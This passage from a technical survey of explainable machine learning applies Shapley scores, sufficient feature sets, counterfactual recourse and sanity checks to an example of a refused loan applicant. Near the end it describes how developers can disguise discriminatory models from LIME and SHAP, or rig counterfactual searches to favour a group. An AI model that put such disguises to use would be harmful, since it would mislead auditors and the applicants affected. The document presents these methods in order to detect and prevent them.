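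Huang and Marques-Silva found small functions for which both rules fail. One is (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3). For the input (1, 0, 1), the third feature is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8. For (1, 1, 1), the first feature is relevant but has a Shapley value of zero.

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a starker example, in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student does. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts none unless they study arts, in which case it predicts seven for those from urban homes and four for those from non-urban homes. For an honours student from an urban home who studies science, honours status alone determines the prediction. Yet honours status has a Shapley value of 0, while the urban home gets 1/12 and science gets −1/2.

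The score is zero because the increases and decreases cancel out when averaged over all the orders in which the facts can be learned. Learning first that she is an honours student lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1. If her subject is already known, the same fact raises it from 1/2 to 1.

These examples are artificial, but the problem also occurs in models that others built for real use. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined a published medical decision tree that uses signs such as neck stiffness and seizures. For 151 of the 768 possible patients, an irrelevant feature's score was larger in absolute value than a relevant feature's.

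### Different questions and repaired scores

The best reply is that Shapley values and sufficient sets serve different purposes. Wäldchen and colleagues had already distinguished them in 2019, although both start from the same expected outputs. Only Shapley values divide a total among the features. In the college example, the scores add up to −5/12, the gap between the student's prediction and the average. Science accounts for that gap because only arts students get high predictions.

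On this reading, the applicant's income score is correct, because her high income counts in her favour until the bank learns about her newer job. Telling her that income affected her refusal would be misleading, however, because with her newer job and missed payment the bank would have refused her at any income. The critics are therefore right about a common use of Shapley values, but they haven't shown that the values divide the gap from the average incorrectly.

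Some researchers also defend SHAP as useful, pointing to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original SHAP paper. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote this defence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. They want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. SHAP does not need to be rigorous for a discovery that scientists later confirm by experiment, but the explanation given to a refused applicant seldom gets such a check.

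The critics have also changed their position. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair the scores and still compute them quickly. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the problem to the choice of v, not to the Shapley value itself. Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the decision and to 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to game theory, where a group of voters either wins or loses.

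For the refused applicant, the repaired scores are 0 for income and 1/2 each for time in the job and the missed payment. For the second applicant, who also has a low income, they are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Other repairs use only the minimal sufficient sets. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers several, including the Holler–Packel index, which is based on how many of those sets contain each feature.

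A repaired score cannot show that the applicant's high income counted in her favour. It also gives the missed payment no credit for preserving the refusal 75% of the time on its own, because 75% is not a guarantee. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) addresses part of this problem by also counting sets of features that are not sufficient, according to how well each feature rules out changes that would reverse the decision.

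The program nuSHAP approximates the 2024 scores. In the 2026 tests it averaged 49 seconds per image of a handwritten digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, but it was slower than SHAP on several small tables. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from each program on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order). The average was 0.84 on a small data set about irises, 0.37 on one about adults' incomes and 0 on the digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the irises but fair for the larger problems.

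For a complex network, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of cases. If the sample consists of past applicants and nobody else in it has the applicant's exact income, nuSHAP will treat her income alone as sufficient, because no case contradicts it. A bank would need to group incomes into bands or create artificial cases before relying on the result.

### What scores cannot reveal about a network

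People often use attributions to predict how a model will respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove that these predictions can fail completely. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline or average output. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of the scores for each model.

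Completeness is not enough, even for a model with one feature, because it does not determine how the prediction changes when the feature changes. Suppose two networks estimate the probability of default from the number of months an applicant has been in their job. Both give 0.6 for an applicant with 18 months, and both average 0.4 across all applicants. Completeness requires the feature's score to be the difference, 0.2, in both networks. Yet one more month in the job could lower the probability in one network and raise it in the other. The averages can still match because the networks also differ for applicants with other lengths of employment.

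The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to allow this, which neural networks easily are. It also assumes that the question concerns the model's behaviour near the input, while the baseline or background includes inputs further away. If someone then uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, there are networks for which her success rates on the two add up to no more than 100%, the same as tossing a coin. This holds whatever rule she uses. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing local behaviour, finding features that a model should not rely on, and advising people how to get a different decision.

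This is a worst-case result, so scores may still be informative about a particular trained network. They are also informative about simpler models. In a linear model, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can work out the weight. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient or LIME, because they are not complete. The gradient is accurate for very small changes wherever the function is smooth, but it can miss the effect of a larger change, as the loan example shows.

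The most reliable way to get around the theorem is to decide exactly what you want to know and test it. Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

### Attributions in credit notices

Attributions fit into US credit notices because the official commentary on Regulation B already lets lenders rank scorecard factors by how far the applicant's points fall below a comparison group's average. When a score is a sum of separate points, this shortfall equals the factor's marginal Shapley value towards refusal, with the comparison group as the background. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a network can therefore calculate SHAP values, rank the features that counted towards refusal, and translate the top few into reasons.

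The lender has to account for the sign of each score when ranking them. If it ranked by size alone and gave the refused applicant three reasons, one would be her income, which counted in her favour.

It also needs to group features that carry the same information. Suppose the bank's file records the missed payment in two columns that always agree. Conditional Shapley values then give 19/96 to each column and 31/96 to time in the job, which becomes the main reason even though the applicant and the decision have not changed. Treating the two columns as one feature restores the original order.

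Feature scores may also mislead when a network uses one feature to correct another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values can all give importance to a suppressor variable, which has no statistical link to the outcome but helps the model remove noise from another feature. For example, if Christmas bonuses inflate the incomes recorded in December, a network might use the month of application to correct for them. A notice that listed the month would accurately name a factor the network used, as US law requires, but the applicant might wrongly conclude that people who apply in December are less likely to repay.

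In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a briefing on the website of the US insurance commissioners' association, Sheh stresses that a SHAP estimate is valid only for the specific case. A lender therefore shouldn't reuse one applicant's ranking for another, or publish it as advice on how to qualify.

Work since 2025 has given lenders more definitions to choose from. *From Abstract to Actionable* proposes comparing each case with one similar, real case instead of an average, and tests this on property prices, polymers and drug discovery. An applicant could easily understand such a comparison. But the refused applicant has three equally close neighbours, and her scores differ depending on which one is used. Comparing her with one gives the whole score to her job, and comparing her with another gives it all to the missed payment. The third, (0, 0, 1), was also refused, so comparing her with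 it gives every feature a score of zero.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which audits competing Shapley definitions for high-stakes uses, notes that the definition of v affects how many features receive a substantial score and whether the explanation contradicts what experts know. Regulation B leaves that definition open, so a lender should at least set the method, the comparison group and the grouping of features before it scores anyone, and record those choices for its regulator.

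## Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual is a changed input, close to the actual one, for which the model gives a different output. It can show a refused applicant what would have got her the loan, which even a correct ranking of every feature may not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed using counterfactuals as explanations. In its example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

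Although Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR required explanations of individual decisions, they wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals for both favourable decisions and refusals, whether or not a human was involved in the decision. The explanation should help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one later. Wachter and Mittelstadt think people can do all three without knowing how the network works. The Court of Justice has since suggested that a similar explanation might satisfy the GDPR.

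### How the search works

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual, the computer holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the actual input x. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Because this kind of search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random inputs and keep the best result.

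The restarts matter in the loan network because a search that started from the second applicant's own data, (0, 0, 1), would find only a change to the missed payment, since her slopes for income and time in the job are both 0.

Changing one of the refused applicant's three facts, either her time in the job or the missed payment, would have reversed the decision. She can't undo a correctly recorded missed payment, so her only recourse is to stay in the job longer. If she started ten months ago, she has to wait more than another fourteen months.

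The second applicant has a harder task, since she needs a higher income as well.

### The link with sufficient sets

A set of features is a minimal reversing change if changing their values can reverse the decision but changing only some of them cannot. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the full collection of these changes determines the full collection of minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. Every minimal sufficient set contains at least one feature from each minimal reversing change, and removing any feature from the set would break this property. The same is true with the two kinds of set swapped.

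| | Refused applicant (1, 0, 1) | Second applicant (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reversing changes | {job}; {payment} | {payment}; {income, job} |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {job, payment} | {income, payment}; {job, payment} |

A set of features is sufficient for a decision exactly when it contains at least one feature from every change that would reverse the decision. If the set shared no feature with some reversing change, someone could make that change while holding the set fixed, and the decision would flip. If the set contains a feature from every reversing change, holding it fixed blocks them all.

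It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal reversing change, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. The refused applicant's income belongs to neither kind of set. A program can also use this link to find the smallest sufficient set, by collecting reversing changes and then looking for the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this is often faster than searching for the set directly.

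The link no longer holds if the bank counts only changes that the applicant can make. She can change only her time in the job, but a short time in the job does not by itself guarantee refusal. A letter based only on feasible changes would therefore leave out the missed payment, which is half the reason for the decision.

### Measuring distance

Wachter and colleagues show that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce impossible results. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. When they measured distance with plain squared differences, one student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed −1.6, and another would have needed 8.4. Test scores vary over a much wider range than grade averages, so the measure treated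 a change of several grade points as small.

Their remedy is to divide each difference by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σk |xk − x′k| / MADk,

where MADk is the median distance of feature k from its own median. The student with the 3.7 average then keeps it, and only the test score changes, from 48 to 32.4. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares also tends to leave most features alone, which makes for a shorter letter. But the formula fails for a yes-or-no feature on which most people agree. If fewer than half of applicants have missed a payment, the median is 0, the spread is 0, and the computer has to divide by zero.

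Spread is also a poor measure of how hard a feature is to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that scaling by spread might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender with one more year in her job or $7,500 more income. The first lender would advise her to wait and the second to earn more, although her circumstances are the same.

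### Deciding which changes to allow

A counterfactual should describe a person who could exist. In the law school data, race takes only the values 0 and 1, but the unrestricted search returned 0.3 and −0.4. On the loan network, the same kind of search could return (1, 0, 0.49), which scores 0.51 but would require the refused applicant to have 0.49 missed payments. Restricting features to their permitted values prevents this, and some methods also require the counterfactual to resemble real people in the data.

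Even a realistic counterfactual may require a change that the person cannot make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, divide features into those that cannot change, such as race, those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those a person can act on, such as a bank balance. Some features, such as age, can change in only one direction, and a lender that ignores this may give an applicant advice that is impossible to follow.

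Locking a feature can hide the fact that a decision depended on it. In the law school data, the search changed black students' race to white, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. If the developers had locked race, these students would have received only advice about test scores. The search never changed white students' race, even though the same network made their predictions, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A bank should probably run two searches, one with every feature free for people who want to contest the decision, and one limited to feasible changes for people who want to reapply.

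The lender also has to decide how many alternatives to offer. The nearest counterfactual tells the second applicant only that she should not have missed a payment. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several different ones. Too many would overwhelm her and help a competitor reconstruct the model.

An accurate counterfactual can also omit something the refused applicant needs to keep. Suppose she learns only that she needs more than two years in her job, so she stays but cuts her hours and loses her high income. Her features are now (0, 1, 1), and the bank refuses her again. Her income played no part in the first refusal, but she needs it for approval, so the bank should tell her in its letter to keep it.

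### What else changes when someone acts

Most counterfactual methods change some features and hold the rest constant, but in practice changing one feature often changes others. If the second applicant finds a better-paid job elsewhere, her time in the job goes back to zero.

Karimi and colleagues give an example in which ignoring such effects makes the advice too demanding. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The usual methods would tell her to earn $100,000 or to save another $5,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

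1. Find the part of her balance that her salary doesn't explain: $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to the new figure, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate her balance: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Their method searches for the action that takes the least effort and whose full effects reverse the decision. In a test on German credit data, the usual method's advice for a 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while their method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 people who were refused, following the usual advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another.

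These savings depend on knowing what causes what. The researchers estimated the causal links from the data and used those same links to judge the advice. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true causal equations. They instead proposed advice that succeeds with high probability.

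Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal relationships out of their counterfactuals, partly because one use of a counterfactual is to find errors in the record. That reasoning works when a stranger's missed payment has been recorded in the applicant's file, since deleting it changes nothing else about the applicant. It doesn't work for advice about what to do next, because following the advice may change other facts about the applicant too.

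### The power that remains with the lender

Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the principal reasons that US credit law requires lenders to give. Both highlight a few features and leave out the rest, but principal reasons tend to name the applicant's greatest shortcomings, while counterfactuals tend to name the ones easiest to fix. Suppose an applicant has a bankruptcy on her record and is three months short of the required time in a job. She might learn about the bankruptcy from the principal reasons and about the three months from the counterfactual. She may want both, because the bankruptcy counted heavily against her even if waiting would get her the loan.

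They argue that both kinds of explanation rest on assumptions that lenders rarely state. Two, already mentioned, are that a change in a feature corresponds to an action and that features can be compared by their spread in the data. A third is that the decision can be treated separately from the rest of a person's life. An applicant may need to leave her job for better health insurance, even if the bank advises her to stay. The last is that the model is stable, gives only yes-or-no answers, and always rewards movement in the recommended direction. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, so an applicant who stays too long could be worse off.

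Each assumption leaves the lender a choice, and it may choose in its own interest. For example, the lender must decide which interest rate its counterfactual is about. It could tell an applicant how to qualify for the rate that earns the lender the most, and she might never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) argues that a lender seeking the highest return may also withhold recourse from some applicants to prevent manipulation, unless a regulator or other third party intervenes.

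The lender could tailor its advice by learning about her health, family and plans, but then it would invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations, that lawmakers consider a legal duty to act in the recipient's interest, and that researchers study what people do with the advice. Disclosure is easy enough to require now. A duty to act in the recipient's interest addresses the cause of the problem, but it would require a bank to recommend loans that earn it less.

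### Advice that fails after retraining

The bank may have a new model by the time the refused applicant has waited fourteen months. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained models on one set of data and generated advice for the people those models rejected. They then trained the same kinds of model on data that was newer, corrected or from another place, and measured how much of the advice no longer worked.

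On bail records from 1978 and 1980, 91% of the advice produced by the method of Wachter and colleagues failed for a small neural network, but only 0.13% failed for a larger one. On German credit data before and after a correction, advice based on a causal model failed 96% of the time for one type of model and never for another. High accuracy didn't mean the advice would hold, since the small bail network was 99% accurate both times. Because failure rates vary this much, a lender can't rely on a rate from someone else's study and has to test its own model.

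Even trivial differences in training can make counterfactuals fail. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained deep networks 100 times after removing one random record from the data, and 100 times from different random starting weights. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that failed, first for a method that looks for the smallest change and then after a correction called Stable Neighbor Search.

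| Data | One record removed | New starting weights | Average distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41%, corrected to 0% | 56%, corrected to 7% | 1.33, rising to 3.40 |
| Taiwanese credit | 30%, corrected to 0% | 78%, corrected to 4% | 1.56, rising to 3.50 |
| FICO home-equity credit | 30%, corrected to 0% | 43%, corrected to 0% | 0.24, rising to 1.71 |

The advice may fail because the smallest change takes an applicant only just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so any shift in the boundary can leave her on the wrong side. Rawal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that advice involving smaller changes fails more often. In a deep network, however, moving further from one boundary can bring her closer to another. Black and colleagues found that distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure on any of their six data sets.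 Stable Neighbor Search instead looks near an existing counterfactual for a point where the network's confidence is high and its score changes slowly.

Advice can also stop working because applicants follow it. If staying in a job longer doesn't make them better borrowers, a retrained model will give less weight to time in the job. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model this cycle and find that advice that accounts for causes reduces the impact of gaming. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) recommends suggesting changes that improve the real outcome, such as the ability to repay, and shows that this advice can remain valid after retraining under a broad range of conditions where ordinary counterfactuals may not.

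### Making advice last

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which looks for advice that still works after plausible changes to the model. Its advice failed more often as the data shifted further, but much less than ordinary counterfactuals did. When *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the experiments, its results were within 15% of the published figures in 36 of 72 cases for ROAR and 17 of 36 for Stable Neighbor Search. The mismatches are less serious than these counts suggest. ROAR's success rates mostly matched, though its costs did not, and many of the mismatches for Stable Neighbor Search arose because the published failure rate was zero, which makes any difference infinitely large in percentage terms.

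Newer methods describe the possible changes to the model more carefully. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a collection of plausible future models and looks for advice they agree on. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, add formal guarantees that the model's confidence will be high and vary little. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) deals with advice that can also become invalid when lenders compress a network to run it with fewer resources.

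All of these methods need some assumption about the future. In *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026), a rule for adding a safety margin had a target success rate of 95%. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, it worked for every case in one group but only 66.4% of another group with a different pattern of prior offences.

Counterfactual explanations also do not protect against a dishonest lender. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a developer can train a network so that the search returns large changes for ordinary applicants, but a much smaller change after a slight, specific alteration to the input. The developer could give that alteration to a favoured group while the advice looked fair to an auditor. The attack worked on four common search methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues. An auditor could detect the manipulation with a method that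 proves no smaller change exists, but such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks.

Longer-lasting advice is usually harder to follow. The applicant might have to stay three years in her job in case the bank raises its threshold. Wachter and colleagues suggested putting the burden on the bank instead. It could keep the old model for her next application, or promise in a contract to approve her if she meets the stated conditions by a certain date. The bank would then bear the risk of a model change, which seems fair, since it decides when to retrain. It could limit that risk by setting an expiry date and requiring that her other circumstances have not worsened. The promise might read: "If you are still in this job after two years, still have a high income and have missed no further payments, we will approve this loan under today's rules."

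## Checking that the explanation is true of the network

A wrong explanation can look just like a right one. The program that computed it may have stopped too early or drawn too few samples, or the bank may have preferred one answer to another. Counterfactuals are easier to check than feature sets or scores, because the checker only has to run the network on the changed input.

Before testing either, the checker should run the network on the applicant's recorded features and confirm that it refuses her. If it approves her, the bank has supplied the wrong network or the wrong record, and no test on it will show anything about her refusal.

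### Keep the named features and vary the rest

This test measures the probability that defines a relevant set. The checker holds the named features at the applicant's values, fills in the others at random, and counts how often the network still refuses the loan. If all loan inputs are equally likely, the probability of refusal is 1 when her newer job and missed payment are held fixed, and 0.5 when her income and missed payment are.

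For a larger network, the checker has to sample the fills. If 300 random fills all leave the refusal unchanged, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all fills would change it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

A bank could always pass this test by listing every feature in the file, so the checker should also free each named feature in turn. Freeing the applicant's time in her job lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, and freeing the missed payment lowers it to 0.5, so both belong in the letter. If the bank had also listed her income, freeing it would leave the score at 1, showing that income was unnecessary.

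More than one set may pass both parts, as in the second applicant's case. A sampled score also still depends on the background distribution.

### Remove features in order of score

To check a ranking, the checker replaces features with random values, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records how quickly the output changes. If the ranking is good, the output changes early. The test also works in reverse. Macdonald and colleagues restored an image's original pixels in order of their scores. The table gives the refused applicant's probability of refusal after zero, one, two and three steps.

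| Ranking | Removing features | Restoring features |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, job, income (the Shapley order) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Job, payment, income | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Income, payment, job | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.25, 0.5, 1 |

The ranking that puts income first does badly on both the removal and restoring tests. The other two rankings do equally well on removal, but the Shapley order does better on restoring, because the missed payment alone preserves the refusal more often than the newer job alone does.

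A common objection, which also applies to relevant sets, is that the output may change only because the altered input is unlike any the network was trained on. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that such tests produce outlier-like images. They covered patches with a blurred copy of the picture to keep it closer to real images, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

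*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy. The tester deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new network on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the fall, because the new network was trained without those features.

But the new network is not the one that refused the applicant. If the bank's file records the missed payment in two columns that always agree, deleting one does not reduce accuracy, even if the original network relied on it entirely. Accuracy is also an average over all applicants. If all eight combinations of loan inputs are equally likely, a network trained without the missed payment could reproduce at most 62.5% of the bank's decisions. The limit is 87.5% for a network trained without income, and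 the same for one trained without time in the job. These two inputs matter equally across all applicants, but this applicant's income made no difference to her refusal. Retraining is therefore better suited to checking an explanation method than to checking a single letter, and outsiders can rarely do it.

### Randomise the weights

An explanation may hardly depend on the network. A program that picked out whatever looked bad in an applicant's file would name the missed payment here, regardless of what the network had computed. To catch this, the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned.

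Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the weights of several image classifiers one layer after another, from the output down to the input. This changed the gradient maps and those from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In the maps from integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible, but the signed scores soon had no correlation with the original ones.

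They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for tabular medical data. SHAP's explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy looked almost the same as its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

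Later researchers disputed the case against Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map may reasonably highlight the digit whether or not the network is trained. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that the result depends on how the tester randomises the weights.

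Binder and colleagues raised two more problems. Pure noise does best on a standard measure of similarity between maps, because two random maps don't resemble each other, so the measure favours noisy gradient maps. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers are intact. If those lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, the surface can't affect any layer above them. When they covered up parts of images instead, Guided Backprop and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients.

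Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that they showed which parts of an image the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because noise would also have passed. Passing shows only that the weights make some difference to the maps, although failing on a suitable task is a good reason to distrust a method.

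### Plant a known rule

For an ordinary network, nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Yona and Greenfeld avoided this problem by choosing the rule themselves. They added rectangles or circles to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Both were 99% accurate. For the same picture, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other.

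They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided Backprop's maps for this network highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon, while its maps for networks without this training highlighted both. So Guided Backprop passed a test it should have failed if its maps didn't depend on the network.

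A bank can test its own method this way by training a copy of its network on invented decisions, such as refusing everyone who applied in March, and checking whether the month appears in the explanations. Success would show that the method can recover a simple rule, but the real network may combine dozens of features. The copy might also have learned a different rule that gives the same answers. To prevent this, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a network could be accurate only by relying on the right object.

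Human markings are a weaker check than a planted rule. In what Binder and colleagues call a localisation test, the map should concentrate on an area that people consider relevant, such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour. The outline shows what the radiologist would look at, which may differ from what the network uses. If the network recognised a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans, a faithful map would highlight the label and fail the test, while a false map that highlighted the tumour would pass. Agreement with radiologists is evidence that a map is plausible, but it shows that the map is faithful only if the tester already knows that the network uses the tumour.

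### Repeat the calculation

Because methods such as LIME draw random samples, the checker should run them several times with different random seeds. The checker should also rerun them after tiny changes to the input that barely affect the score, such as adding €1 to the applicant's income. If the main reasons keep changing, the reasons given in the applicant's letter depended partly on chance.

Krishna and colleagues reduced this problem by adding samples until the scores stopped changing much. For LIME, they settled on 3,000 altered copies of each case in their two tabular data sets. In the expert ratings by Sovrano and colleagues, LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE share the lowest mark for stability, while SHAP gets 4 out of 5.

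A stable explanation can still be false. A program that gave income as the reason for every refusal would always give the same explanation, even when the network had refused for another reason. Some accurate explanations also vary between similar cases, since near a threshold a small change in the input can change which facts matter to the decision.

### When methods disagree

In practice, data scientists often compare several methods with one another. Of the 25 whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers measured agreement between explanations A and B as

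|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k,

the share of the k highest-scoring features that both have in common. Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both.

The study compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for some defendants. Agreement was generally lower on the German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which large patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

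Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is a bad sign because it favors explanations that seem plausible.

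Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the loan example showed. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust when training a model.

When two explanation methods disagree, it is more useful to test the network's output. Relevance propagation gives the refused applicant's time in the job a score of 0, while integrated gradients from the baseline (1, 1, 0) give it 1/2. The checker can run the network on (1, 1, 1) and see that it approves her, so her time in the job belongs in the letter.

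### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

These checks work best when the people who control the network want to know the truth. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as when engineers debug a model, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. An applicant refused by a bank may be looking for evidence of discrimination, which gives the bank a reason to send her an explanation she can't contest.

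The bank can do this without stating anything false, because it chooses the method, its settings, the reference data, and often the network itself from several that are about equally accurate. Using a common type of model on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In a simple test on a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. They conclude that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision, so an examiner usually can't show that the bank sent the wrong one.

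A dishonest bank could go further and disguise a discriminatory model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised models that decided purely by race or sex. The table shows how often the explanation ranked a harmless feature first.

| Data | Feature behind the decisions | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
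| German credit | Sex | 91% | 85% |

The models disguised from LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly discriminatory ones. Those disguised from SHAP matched the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases. Slack and colleagues had full control of their models, and their results don't show how often companies disguise models this way. But they show that an innocent-looking explanation from LIME or SHAP is not evidence that a lender treats people equally.

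Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't query the model and still needs to know what to correct or change. Their claim that no correct explanation exists applies better to scores than to specific statements about the network's output, which an examiner can check. But checking only for truth won't stop the bank from choosing the true statement that suits it best.

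### Making manipulation harder

Banks would have less freedom to choose among explanations if they had to fix the network, the method and its settings before anyone applied. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to enforce this without revealing the network. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights but keeps them secret. With each decision, it sends a proof that it ran the agreed version of LIME on those weights. The bank and the customer both contribute to the random numbers, so the bank can't keep drawing samples until it likes the result. In tests on small networks, a proof took the bank at most 1.5 minutes to produce and the customer 0.12 seconds to check.

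However, the proof shows only that the explanation was calculated correctly. If a bank committed to one of Slack and colleagues' disguised models, every proof would be valid, but the explanations would still make the model look harmless.

The bank should also log the features exactly as the network received them, along with the network's version, the method's settings and the random seeds. Otherwise, it could explain a corrected record or a newer network instead of the record and network that led to the refusal.

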